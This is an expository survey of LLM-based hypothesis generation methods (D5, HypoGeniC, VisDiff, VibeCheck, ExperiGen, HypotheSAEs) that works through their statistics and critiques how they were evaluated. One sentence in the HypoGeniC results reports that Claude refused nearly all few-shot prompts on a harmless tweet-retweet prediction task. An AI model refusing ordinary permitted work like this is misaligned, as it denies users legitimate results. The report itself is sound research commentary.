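| Test | Spurious findings expected from 60 | Chance of at least one | True hypothesis survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs, p < 0.05 | 3 | 95% | 64% |
| 400 pairs, p < 0.05/60 | 0.05 | 5% | 12% |
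| 400 pairs, then 400 fresh pairs, p < 0.05 each time | 0.15 | 14% | 41% |
| 800 pairs, p < 0.05/60 | 0.05 | 5% | 37% |

With the same 800 pairs, a stricter threshold and fresh texts work about equally well. Fresh texts also guard against another problem. The proposer has read some of the original texts, so a hypothesis may describe a chance pattern in them, and a stricter threshold doesn't fully account for that. D5 therefore reserves half of each collection for checking the results.

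D5 uses a significance threshold of 0.001, which is nearly as strict as 0.05/60. Zhong and colleagues ran the system on 675 real problems and got 3,296 findings. If all the hypotheses were false, testing 60 in each direction on each problem would produce only about 81 findings by chance, so luck can't explain most of the 3,296.

The p-values here describe the judgments of Flan-T5, the model that tests the hypotheses, so a small p-value doesn't correct for bias in those judgments. In a comparison of airline reviews, Flan-T5 put the validity of "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, while crowdworkers put it at 0.16. The model's figure was higher in all five examples in the main text. Some of that gap may come from selection, since a hypothesis that passes a strict test often does so partly by luck. In a small experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a proposer on hypotheses that it had scored highly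 itself. Validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own judgment but only from 0.07 to 0.10 by people's.

Human checks are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues paid about $1,500 to test only 21 of the findings on the reserved texts. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a researcher keeps to a chosen level, q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, and keeps the findings with the first k p-values. With q at 10%, 13 of the 21 passed. This pass rate isn't an estimate for the other 3,275 findings, because the researchers chose these 21 partly for being likely to pass.

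A hypothesis that passes every test can still mislead people about causes. For example, women's descriptions of happy moments mentioned "children or family" more often than men's. Zhong and colleagues point out that women may mention people in general more often, and that crowdworkers who associate women with family may have judged the texts accordingly.

### Models whose parameters are sentences

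D5 returns separate sentences, some of them paraphrases of each other. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, instead fit several sentences together as the parameters of one statistical model. Each sentence φ becomes a feature that is 1 if a language model judges it true of a text and 0 otherwise. The probability of a text x is then proportional to

exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …),

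where the w's are ordinary numerical weights. Their example gives "is in English" a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3. A French article about sports gets e³ and an English article about cooking gets e⁻⁵, so the French one is about 3,000 times as probable. The same features can define clusters, follow trends over time, or act as the inputs to a logistic regression that classifies texts.

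The weights are easy to fit, but gradient descent can't adjust a sentence a little at a time. The method therefore temporarily replaces each sentence with a vector, which gradient descent can fit. The vector's dot product with a text's embedding (a list of numbers representing the text) replaces the true-or-false feature. The method then sorts a sample of texts by this dot product and asks a language model what makes a text more likely to appear late in the list. The answers become candidate sentences. After this first pass, the method repeatedly removes the least useful sentence and looks for a better one in the same way.

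This extra work improved the results on data with known answers. Zhong and colleagues compared the texts each learned sentence selected with those the true sentence selected, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed texts and wrong inclusions. The average F1 over five clustering datasets was 0.64, compared with 0.27 for simply asking a model for sentences. On a classification dataset whose classes combined a topic, a place and a language, the scores were 0.73 and 0.51.

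The learned sentences were often broader or narrower than the true ones. On a set of encyclopedia entries, "schools" matched the true category "school" almost perfectly, but the closest match to "artist" was "music", with an F1 of 0.37. One learned sentence about plant and animal species was the best match for both "plant" and "animal". The method is also slow because a language model has to check every candidate sentence on every text.

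Zhong and colleagues also applied the classifier to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus had similar overall ratings. The learned sentences showed that people preferred Llama when the question was open-ended or thought-provoking and Claude when it was technical or contained code. The site's maintainers had reached a similar conclusion by reading the data.

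### The same method for images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to images with a method called VisDiff. One model captions each image, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on 20 captions from each set. CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits an image, then ranks the proposals on the full sets. Each proposal's score is the probability that a random image from the first set fits the phrase better than a random image from the second. This is the same measure as the 2022 classification accuracy, except that a model judges the fit instead of people.

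VisDiff was tested on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In a hard pair, one set shows people practicing yoga in the mountains and the other shows people meditating there. On the 50 hard pairs, VisDiff scored 61% for its first answer and 80% for the best of its first five, with half credit for partial matches. With the same captions and proposer, replacing CLIP as the ranker with a model that gave yes-or-no answers about each image lowered the first-answer score to 38%. CLIP's graded scores probably help because many phrases fit an image only partly.

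VisDiff also drops any candidate whose t-test has a p-value above 0.05. About one in twenty worthless candidates still passes this filter, so on a real dataset, separating the good candidates from the worthless ones depends mostly on the ranking.

### Comparing the outputs of language models

The most common recent use is to find out how two language models behave differently. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o look for scales on which two models' answers to the same prompts differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models then judged which answer was higher on each scale, seeing every pair in both orders, and the system dropped scales on which the judges rarely agreed. On votes involving Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, with ten such scales, the system identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time but predicted which answer people preferred only 61%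 of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with ten differences that 200 human annotators had found between people's answers and ChatGPT's. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it sticks to the literal question. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o missed these because it has the same weaknesses. Having the executor check more texts wouldn't help, because it only tests differences the proposer has suggested.

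Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a single score hides two separate properties of a hypothesis. Frequency is how often the hypothesis applies to a pair of answers, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it applies. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 test prompts. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the number of prompts gives that hypothesis a score of 0.034. A close to useless hypothesis that applies to every pair and is right 51.7% of the time gets the same score.

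In one comparison, hypotheses written directly by a language model were about as accurate as ones from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model wrote that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method identified its use of the pipe and hyphen characters. A simple text search found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

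Neither method found the planted behavior in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. The model never mentioned this assumption on the test prompts, so there was nothing in the text to describe. The choice of prompts therefore limits what any of these methods can find. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead looks for contexts in which one model is more likely than another to produce particular words, such as "were" in "if you were".

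People still need to read some of the outputs. In the user studies in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a graph that merged many answers into one picture helped people judge which of two sets of answers was more varied. But they identified specific differences between the sets more accurately with a plain list of the answers.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, apply the lessons about testing most strictly. They compare a model before and after it is modified. A proposer model reads about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and writes one hypothesis. A second model then sees the hypothesis and single answers to prompts the proposer never saw, and scores how well each answer matches either version. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select hypotheses,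 limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents, compared with roughly $70 for each finding that crowdworkers checked in the D5 study.

One of the modified models was a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed, though a plain 0.05 threshold would let through about seven false ones. On prompts asking for completions about people and other real-world subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and the differences were small. The modified model more often left blanks or got people's roles wrong.

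After ten edits to individual facts, one of them about Albania's capital, another model started describing entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard yes-or-no test of the model's attitudes found almost no change.

Pope and colleagues also planted differences by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona. At least one hypothesis matched the persona in every run, and about 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. The matching hypotheses distinguished the two copies with an AUC of 0.96, where AUC is the same random-pair probability that VisDiff uses for ranking. The non-matching hypotheses had an AUC of 0.90. They usually described related but less specific traits, and nearly all passed the corrected test on held-out prompts.

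## HypoGeniC: improving a list of hypotheses from labeled examples

D5 writes all of its hypotheses before it tests any of them, so the mistakes of one batch can't improve the next. HypoGeniC, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, keeps a list of hypotheses and tests them on one labeled example after another. When the list gets too many examples wrong, the proposer reads those examples and writes new hypotheses to cover them. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who learned rules for hospital readmissions.)

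### How the list changes

The proposer reads ten labeled examples and writes a first list of hypotheses. The list can hold at most 3 hypotheses in some experiments and 20 in others. The algorithm then goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it selects the hypotheses with the highest reward (2 from a list of 3, or 10 from a list of 20), and the executor predicts the label separately with each selected hypothesis.

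If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a store of mistakes. The number required rises during training, so the list changes often at the start and rarely near the end. When the store holds ten examples, the proposer uses them to write one new hypothesis for the short list or five for the long one. The algorithm then empties the store and cuts the list back to its maximum size by dropping the hypotheses with the lowest reward.

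The reward of hypothesis i is

rᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ + α √(ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of examples that have tested the hypothesis, cᵢ is how many of them it got right, t is the number of training examples seen so far, and α is 0.5. The first term is accuracy. The second is a bonus for hypotheses with few tests, which Zhou and colleagues took from the upper confidence bound method for gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler should mostly play the machine that has paid best so far, but a machine with a poor record over three plays may only have been unlucky.

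Suppose the algorithm has seen 50 hotel reviews and the list holds three hypotheses. It uses review 51 to test the two with the highest reward. The hypothesis about the purpose of the trip gives the right label and the one about superlatives gives the wrong one.

| Hypothesis | Right/tested | Reward before | Right/tested | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews mention the purpose of the trip | 26/40 | 0.650 + 0.156 = 0.806 | 27/41 | 0.659 + 0.155 = 0.813 |
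| Invented reviews use superlatives | 6/10 | 0.600 + 0.313 = 0.913 | 6/11 | 0.545 + 0.299 = 0.844 |
| Genuine reviews are short | 9/20 | 0.450 + 0.221 = 0.671 | 9/20 | 0.450 + 0.222 = 0.672 |

The superlatives hypothesis has the highest reward despite its lower accuracy, because the algorithm has tested it only ten times. It still leads after the miss, but a second miss on the next review would lower its reward to 0.787, below that of the hypothesis about the purpose of the trip. The hypothesis not being tested gains a little reward as t grows, so the algorithm may eventually try it again.

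The bonus also helps new hypotheses replace old ones. A new hypothesis is first scored on the ten stored mistakes and the ten initial examples. After 100 training examples, its bonus is about 0.24, compared with 0.11 for one tested on all 100. A new hypothesis with 55% accuracy therefore ranks above an old one with 65% accuracy. The 55% is probably an overestimate, because the proposer had read half of the 20 examples when it wrote the hypothesis.

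HypoGeniC gives low rewards to hypotheses that are usually wrong and drops them, even though they can be useful when there are only two labels. In that case, a hypothesis that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a researcher can reverse it. In the paper's illustration, the claim that tweets with links get fewer retweets is near the bottom of the list with a reward of 0.32, and the opposite claim appears among the paper's findings.

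### Four ways to predict

During training, the executor applies one hypothesis at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of using the finished list to label a new text.

The simplest uses the hypothesis with the highest training accuracy. The executor sees that rule and the new text, with no labeled examples.

In the weighted vote, a model first judges which of the top hypotheses are relevant to the text. The executor then predicts a label from each relevant hypothesis separately, again without examples, and each prediction is weighted by that hypothesis's training accuracy. If a hypothesis with an accuracy of 0.70 predicts "truthful" and two with accuracies of 0.62 and 0.60 predict "deceptive", the text is labeled "deceptive" because the total weights are 1.22 and 0.70.

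In one-step adaptive inference, the model applies one hypothesis to each new text. The prompt lists several hypotheses, each with five training examples that it labeled correctly, and the model chooses the hypothesis whose examples most resemble the new text. Before this step, the algorithm removes near-duplicate hypotheses, which it recognizes because they label the same training examples correctly.

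Two-step adaptive inference uses one prompt to choose a rule and a second to predict the label. The examples affect which rule the model picks, but the executor receives only that rule and the new text.

### Shoes, hotels, headlines and tweets

Zhou and colleagues used 200 training examples and 300 test examples for each of four tasks. The first task is synthetic. Each example describes a customer's age, height, gender, hat, shirt and bag, and the executor has to predict which of six shoe colors the customer will buy. The planted rule is that the shoes are the same color as the shirt.

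The other three tasks use real data. The first is to tell 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from 800 invented ones, which people can barely do. The second is to pick the headline that got more clicks in experiments where the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. The third is to pick the tweet that got more retweets in each of 13,174 pairs by the same author on the same topic. The table gives accuracy in percent for few-shot prompting with three examples, for HypoGeniC, and for RoBERTa after ordinary training.

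| Method | Shoes | Hotel reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, few-shot | 75.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1, HypoGeniC | 100.0 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral, few-shot | 79.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Mixtral, HypoGeniC | 98.0 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 49.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HypoGeniC | 100.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa, 200 examples | 100.0 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
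| RoBERTa, 1,000 examples | 100.0 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |

All three models found the planted rule about shirts. Mixtral still got 2% of the shoe colors wrong because it sometimes picked a random color for the sake of "variety" instead of applying the rule, which is a failure of rule fidelity.

HypoGeniC's average gain over few-shot prompting was 31.7 points on shoes, 13.9 on hotel reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets. The tweet figure is inflated because Claude's safety training made it refuse nearly all of the few-shot prompts. Without Claude, the average gain on tweets is 6.5 points. Most of the differences on headlines are smaller than the margin of error, about 5.5 points either way for each score.

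The comparison also favors HypoGeniC in other ways. Its scores are the best across two list sizes, five amounts of training data and four ways of predicting, and they were apparently chosen by their results on the test examples. With only the best single rule, 200 training examples and the better list size, the average gain on hotel reviews falls from 13.9 points to 7.9, and on headlines HypoGeniC does slightly worse than few-shot prompting. On the real tasks, the prompt with a hypothesis tells the model to think step by step, while the few-shot prompt asks for an answer right away, so some of the gain could come from the extra reasoning.

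Another possible explanation for Claude's result on hotel reviews is that the rule mostly corrected a tendency to choose the wrong label. With no rule and no examples, Claude got 31% of the reviews right, far worse than guessing. If every answer was one of the two labels, choosing the opposite label each time would have scored 69%, about the same as its best single rule at 67.3%.

Zhou and colleagues also report oracle inference, which counts a text as correct if any hypothesis on the list gives the right label. Its accuracy is 84% to 89% on the real tasks, but on a task with two labels, three random guesses would include the right one 87.5% of the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the hypotheses are good, though the paper interprets it that way.

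The out-of-domain test is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues applied the hypotheses about Chicago hotels to reviews from four cities and other websites. The accuracy of RoBERTa, trained on 200 examples, fell from 84.0% to 73.0%. The best single rule became more accurate with every model, rising from 67.3% to 71.7% with Claude, from 61.3% to 64.7% with Mixtral and from 57.3% to 60.7% with GPT-3.5. A version of Llama 2 trained on 1,000 examples was still far more accurate, at 88.7%.

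One-step adaptive inference was the best method on the Chicago reviews, but out of domain it lost 1.7 points with Claude, 8.3 with Mixtral and 4.0 with GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the Chicago examples in its prompt, which influence the model even though it is instructed to use only the chosen rule. Its higher score in Chicago therefore came partly from the examples. Methods that show the executor only the rules are a better test of how good the rules are.

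As with iPrompt, the choice of executor mattered more than the choice of proposer. GPT-3.5's best hypothesis about hotel reviews reached 57.3% accuracy when GPT-3.5 applied it and 75.3% when Claude did. The higher figure also beat Claude's own best hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues concede that accuracy may therefore not reflect a hypothesis's quality.

### Which hypotheses were new

Zhou and colleagues searched Google Scholar for earlier studies of the same datasets and marked each hypothesis as known or new. The table lists paraphrases of some of these hypotheses.

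| Task | Already in the literature | New, according to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Invented reviews use more emotional words and more superlatives | Genuine reviews mention weddings, special occasions or the purpose of the trip |
| Headlines | Vivid language gets more clicks | Personal or relatable framing gets more clicks |
| Tweets | Short tweets get more retweets | Naming influential people or organizations gets more retweets |

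One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses seems to contradict an earlier result. It treats future travel plans as a sign of a genuine review, while a 2011 study found that the word "future" was a sign of an invented one. Both could be right, because a count of single words can't distinguish travel plans from an angry guest's promise never to come back "in the future", which may also appear in reviews.

"New" here means that a manual search found nothing, which is a weak test. Zhou and colleagues didn't test each hypothesis for statistical significance. A hypothesis about weddings is hard to judge from accuracy alone, because most reviews don't mention a wedding. If 5% of reviews do, and the rule is right on 90% of those while the executor guesses on the rest, the overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52. A vague rule that is right on 60% of all reviews would score higher.

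### Adding published papers

HypoGeniC scores hypotheses only on its own labeled examples, so the ones it ranks highest may fit only that dataset. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also uses published research. For each task, the researchers collected up to ten papers by hand and had a model summarize them. One version of their method, HypoRefine, revises each new hypothesis by passing it back and forth between a prompt with these summaries and a prompt with the wrongly predicted examples. The other version fills half of a 20-item list with hypotheses from the papers and half with the best ones from the data.

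They tested these lists on out-of-domain data for five tasks, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Hypotheses from papers alone did worse than few-shot prompting. The best combination of papers and data beat HypoGeniC by 3.37 points on average, but that average uses the best of three combinations for each task and model. If we choose the half-and-half list with HypoGeniC in advance for every task and model, the average gain is 1.9 points.

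The papers helped where researchers had already studied the signs people look for. HypoRefine beat HypoGeniC by an average of 3.9 points on hotel reviews, persuasive texts and posts about stress, but trailed it by 13.6 points on detecting AI-written stories. Liu and colleagues think the papers on AI-written text contain few insights that a person could use, because that field mostly builds detectors that people can't interpret.

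They also gave the hypotheses to people. Each of 60 participants judged 14 texts, and half of the participants saw three hypotheses while they worked. On AI-written stories, accuracy was 58.9% without the hypotheses and 73.1% with them (p = 0.01). On hotel reviews, it was 57.1% without them and 64.6% with them (p = 0.04). This is a useful check because people don't share the executor's prior, although they have priors of their own. On the stories, participants most often used the hypothesis that people write more conversationally and AI more formally.

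The experiment was small, and the researchers picked the three hypotheses partly by their own judgment. The control group got no advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hypotheses from HypoRefine help more than three sensible tips from a person or from a model that had seen no data.

In a separate survey, 30 people with graduate degrees in social science rated hypotheses about hotel reviews on a five-point scale. HypoRefine's hypotheses averaged 4.2 for clarity and plausibility but 2.9 for novelty. Google's NotebookLM, working from the papers alone, scored 3.0 for novelty, which was not significantly higher. Its hypotheses also predicted badly.

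### Did the proposer already know the answer?

A proposer's training data probably contained a lot of text about fake reviews, including the studies of this dataset, so it could write "invented reviews use superlatives" without seeing any examples. Zhou and colleagues respond that the models hadn't memorized the data, because they did badly on the tasks without hypotheses, and that some of the hypotheses weren't in the literature.

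Neither answer settles the matter, because a model may have learned the theory in training without memorizing the labels, and it can generate ideas about weddings that no researcher has published. Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test, though for a different purpose. In one of their baselines, the model generates hypotheses from a description of the task, without papers or data. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy with those hypotheses and with HypoGeniC's.

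| Task | GPT-4o mini, no data | GPT-4o mini, HypoGeniC | Llama, no data | Llama, HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hotel reviews | 68.7 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| AI stories, learned from Llama's | 49.0 | 81.7 | 50.7 | 78.7 |
| AI stories, learned from GPT-4o mini's | 53.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 78.0 |
| More persuasive of two texts | 86.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Stress in Reddit posts | 65.0 | 76.6 | 66.2 | 75.5 |

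The objection seems right for persuasion, where the examples added nothing. It looks wrong for AI-written stories, where the hypotheses the model wrote without data did about as well as guessing and those written from data did much better. The other tasks fall in between. But even a large gain doesn't prove that the proposer discovered anything. HypoGeniC filters hypotheses by their training accuracy and the no-data baseline doesn't, so the data may only have helped to pick the best of the hypotheses the model could have written without it. Filtering the no-data hypotheses in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

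The rules for identifying AI-written stories may also work less well when one model writes them and another applies them. On one of the two story datasets, Llama's best rules scored 81.3% when Llama applied them and 57.0% when GPT-4o mini did.

### Filtering rules by coverage and confidence

Another way to answer the objection is to use a task where the model's habits lead to wrong answers. Zhu, Xue and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), using addition in bases 9, 11 and 16. GPT-4 gets 99.1% of sums right in base 10, but with worked examples in its prompt it averaged only 57.4% in the other three bases.

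Zhu and colleagues' method builds a library of rules from training questions. The model solves each question step by step and writes out every rule it uses, such as "5 + 4 = 10" in base 9. The method then compares the final answer with the correct one. A rule's coverage is the number of solutions that used it, and its confidence is the fraction of those solutions that ended in the right answer. A rule enters the library if both are high enough. They tried minimum coverage from 1 to 3 and minimum confidence from 0.1 to 0.9.

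For example, if "5 + 4 = 10" appears in 12 solutions and 9 of them are right, its confidence is 0.75. The wrong rule "5 + 4 = 9" might appear in 6 solutions, none of them right, for a confidence of 0. A correct rule can have a lower confidence because other steps in the same solutions were wrong, which is one reason the confidence threshold has to be well below 1. The coverage threshold removes rules that were right once by luck.

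With the library in its prompt, GPT-4's average accuracy on addition in the unfamiliar bases rose from 57.4% to 78.4%. The rules came from two-digit sums, and the test included numbers of up to four digits. On questions about how two family members are related, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions rose from 21.2% to 37.6% with its own rules and to 48.4% with GPT-4's, but GPT-4's addition rules raised its addition accuracy only from 20.8% to 23.7%.

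These results show that a model can use labeled answers to correct its habitual mistakes. They are weaker evidence that it can discover new rules, since GPT-4 can work out 5 + 4 in base 9 without any data and the labels only remove its errors. The method also needs a model that already gets at least about 20% of the training questions right.

But coverage and confidence would help with the wedding problem. They are similar to the separate frequency and accuracy measures that Kempf and colleagues recommend. A rule that covers 5% of reviews and is right on 90% of those would stand out.

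### Agents that run the statistical tests

A hypothesis can predict well because of a confounder in the data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress between 2005 and 2007. HypotheSAEs, a method that picks out predictive text features before naming them, found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. The majority party uses the phrase most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the phrase predicts a Democratic speaker.

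Their system, ExperiGen, has one agent that proposes hypotheses and another that tests them. The testing agent decides which features to measure and what else to control for. It writes code for anything a program can count, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether a comment cites evidence. It then runs a statistical test and returns the p-value and effect size, which the proposing agent uses to revise the hypothesis, for up to T rounds. The system accepts a version only if its p-value is below 0.05/T (the Bonferroni correction) and then starts on an idea that differs from the ones it has accepted. In the Congress case, ExperiGen found the same correlation at first, but the proposing agent asked for a test that controlled for the session, and the effect disappeared.

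The correction accounts for the T rounds spent on each idea but not for the number of ideas, so false findings can still add up as the system tries more ideas. Sengupta and colleagues also run a regression on held-out data to count significant hypotheses, and by that count ExperiGen found two to four times as many as earlier methods. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20% to 25% of the earlier methods'.

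The testing agent can write code, so it can also check hypotheses that can't be tested on a single text. On a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, early replies succeeded 19.9% of the time and later ones 9.5%. HypoGeniC's executor processes one comment at a time, so it couldn't have tested whether early replies do better.

ExperiGen also predicted better than HypoGeniC. Five of its ten tasks came from *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing methods that generate hypotheses. With GPT-4o as executor, ExperiGen scored 85.2% on out-of-domain hotel reviews, compared with 77.7% for HypoGeniC and 75.8% for few-shot prompting. Unlike in the original paper, the few-shot prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and HypoGeniC's advantage over them was much smaller. On out-of-domain posts about stress, few-shot prompting scored 81.6%, ahead of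 ExperiGen at 80.8% and HypoGeniC at 67.2%.

Five professors rated 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion and judged 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The share judged worth pursuing is 70% in the paper's abstract but 76% in its main text. Only 76% is possible with 25 ratings, since 70% of 25 is 17.5. Across all the datasets, a literature search found no earlier record of about 40% of the significant hypotheses.

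Sengupta and colleagues tested one hypothesis in a randomized experiment with a large consumer brand. ExperiGen had found that web forms get more sign-ups if they are centered and have a soft shadow. Half of the visitors saw the existing page and half saw the new design. The new design got about 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the existing page. Random assignment rules out the kind of confounding that undermined the Congress hypothesis, but the new design combined centering with a shadow, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

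## HypotheSAEs: picking predictive text features first and naming them afterwards

HypoGeniC's proposer is given about ten examples at a time, and its executor needs several model calls for every training text, so the method becomes slow and expensive with 200,000 restaurant reviews. HypotheSAEs, introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reverses the order of proposing and testing. It first uses ordinary statistics to find features of the texts that predict the label. A language model then names only the features that predict best, and each name is a hypothesis.

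### Three steps

The method starts with a pretrained model's embedding of each text, which is a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

A sparse autoencoder converts the embedding into values that are easier to name. It is a small network that turns its input into M hidden values, called features, and then rebuilds the input from them. For each text, it sets all but the k largest features to zero:

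z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)), ê = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here e is the embedding, z holds the features, ê is the rebuilt embedding, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize ‖e − ê‖², without labels. A collection of headlines may cover hundreds of concepts, but each headline covers only a few. A network that must rebuild a headline's embedding from eight features therefore tends to use each feature for one recurring concept, such as protests or cats. A larger M gives finer distinctions. A small autoencoder might have one feature for prices in restaurant reviews, while a larger one might separate high prices from low ones.

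The second step fits a regression that predicts the label from all the features. It minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|βⱼ|, on the weights βⱼ. This penalty, known as the lasso, makes most of the weights exactly zero, and the method adjusts λ until the desired number of nonzero weights remains, usually 20. This step runs without a language model, so it can use every labeled text.

In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that only the strong ones share. The weak texts make a harder contrast than unrelated texts would, because they resemble the strong ones. GPT-4o writes three names for each feature. The smaller GPT-4o mini then applies each name to 100 strong and 100 weak texts, and the method keeps the name with the highest F1 score. The paper calls this score fidelity.

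To test the hypotheses, GPT-4o mini answers yes or no to each one for every held-out text, and another regression predicts the label from these answers alone. The resulting classifier is 20 sentences, each with a numerical weight, and works without the autoencoder.

### What gets lost between a feature and its name

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much predictive power a feature can lose when it gets a name. Let Z be 1 if the feature fires on a text, Ẑ be 1 if the name is true of the text, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature's separation is

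S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

and S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the name. Precision is how often the feature fires when the name is true, and recall is how often the name is true when the feature fires. The result is

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

So S(Ẑ) is at least S(Z) − δ. A name that fits a predictive feature closely must also be predictive, which is why the method can search for features first and name them afterwards.

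For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 of 1,000 headlines, and 70% of those get many clicks, compared with 50% of the rest. The feature's separation is 0.20. The last column of the table assumes that the name's errors are unrelated to clicks.

| Name | Headlines it fits | Feature fires on | δ | Guaranteed separation | Likely separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions being shocked" | 100 | 95 of them | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
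| "mentions a strong emotion" | 160 | 80 of them | 0.60 | none | 0.10 |
| "tells a story" | 500 | 100 of them | 1.60 | none | 0.04 |

"Tells a story" fits every headline that activates the feature but loses 80% of the separation, because it also fits 400 others.

Movva and colleagues saw the same effect with real features. They took the 20 most predictive features of Yelp restaurant reviews, had GPT-4o write ten names for each, and compared each feature's highest-fidelity name with its lowest-fidelity one. Together, the best names explained 76% of the variance in star ratings on held-out reviews, and the worst explained 61%. The better name predicted more for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variance on its own, while a vaguer name that covered any attempt by the restaurant to deal with a complaint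 explained 0.3%.

The inequality guarantees little at the fidelity the method usually reaches, though. The average F1 score was 0.84, and if that held across all texts, δ would be about 0.16 or more. On the headlines, 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses had a separation of 0.16 or less. The fidelity score also leaves out texts that don't activate the feature, so a name can score well even if it also fits many of those texts. The held-out test is therefore needed to show that a name predicts anything.

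The step that loses the most predictive power varies by dataset. On headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the embeddings with the autoencoder's features, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. On speeches from the US Congress, the only loss came from keeping 20 of the 4,096 features. On Yelp, most of the loss came from naming the features and having GPT-4o mini apply the names, which lowered the explained variance by 6 percentage points. The names may have been imperfect, GPT-4o mini may have applied them badly, or yes-or-no answers may have been too coarse.

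### Planted topics

To test whether HypotheSAEs could recover known topics, Movva and colleagues labeled Wikipedia articles 1 if they belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise, then repeated this with fifteen topics and with bills from Congress. They compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC, NLParam (the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words* that fits sentences as parameters), and BERTopic, an older tool that groups similar texts into topics. The table shows the average F1 score between each planted topic and its closest hypothesis.

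| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

On the five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs identified articles about episodes of *The Simpsons* with an F1 of 0.92. Its rule for roads in the northeastern United States, "is about a New York State Route", was too narrow, and its rule for battles since 1800 was too broad because it covered historical battles in general.

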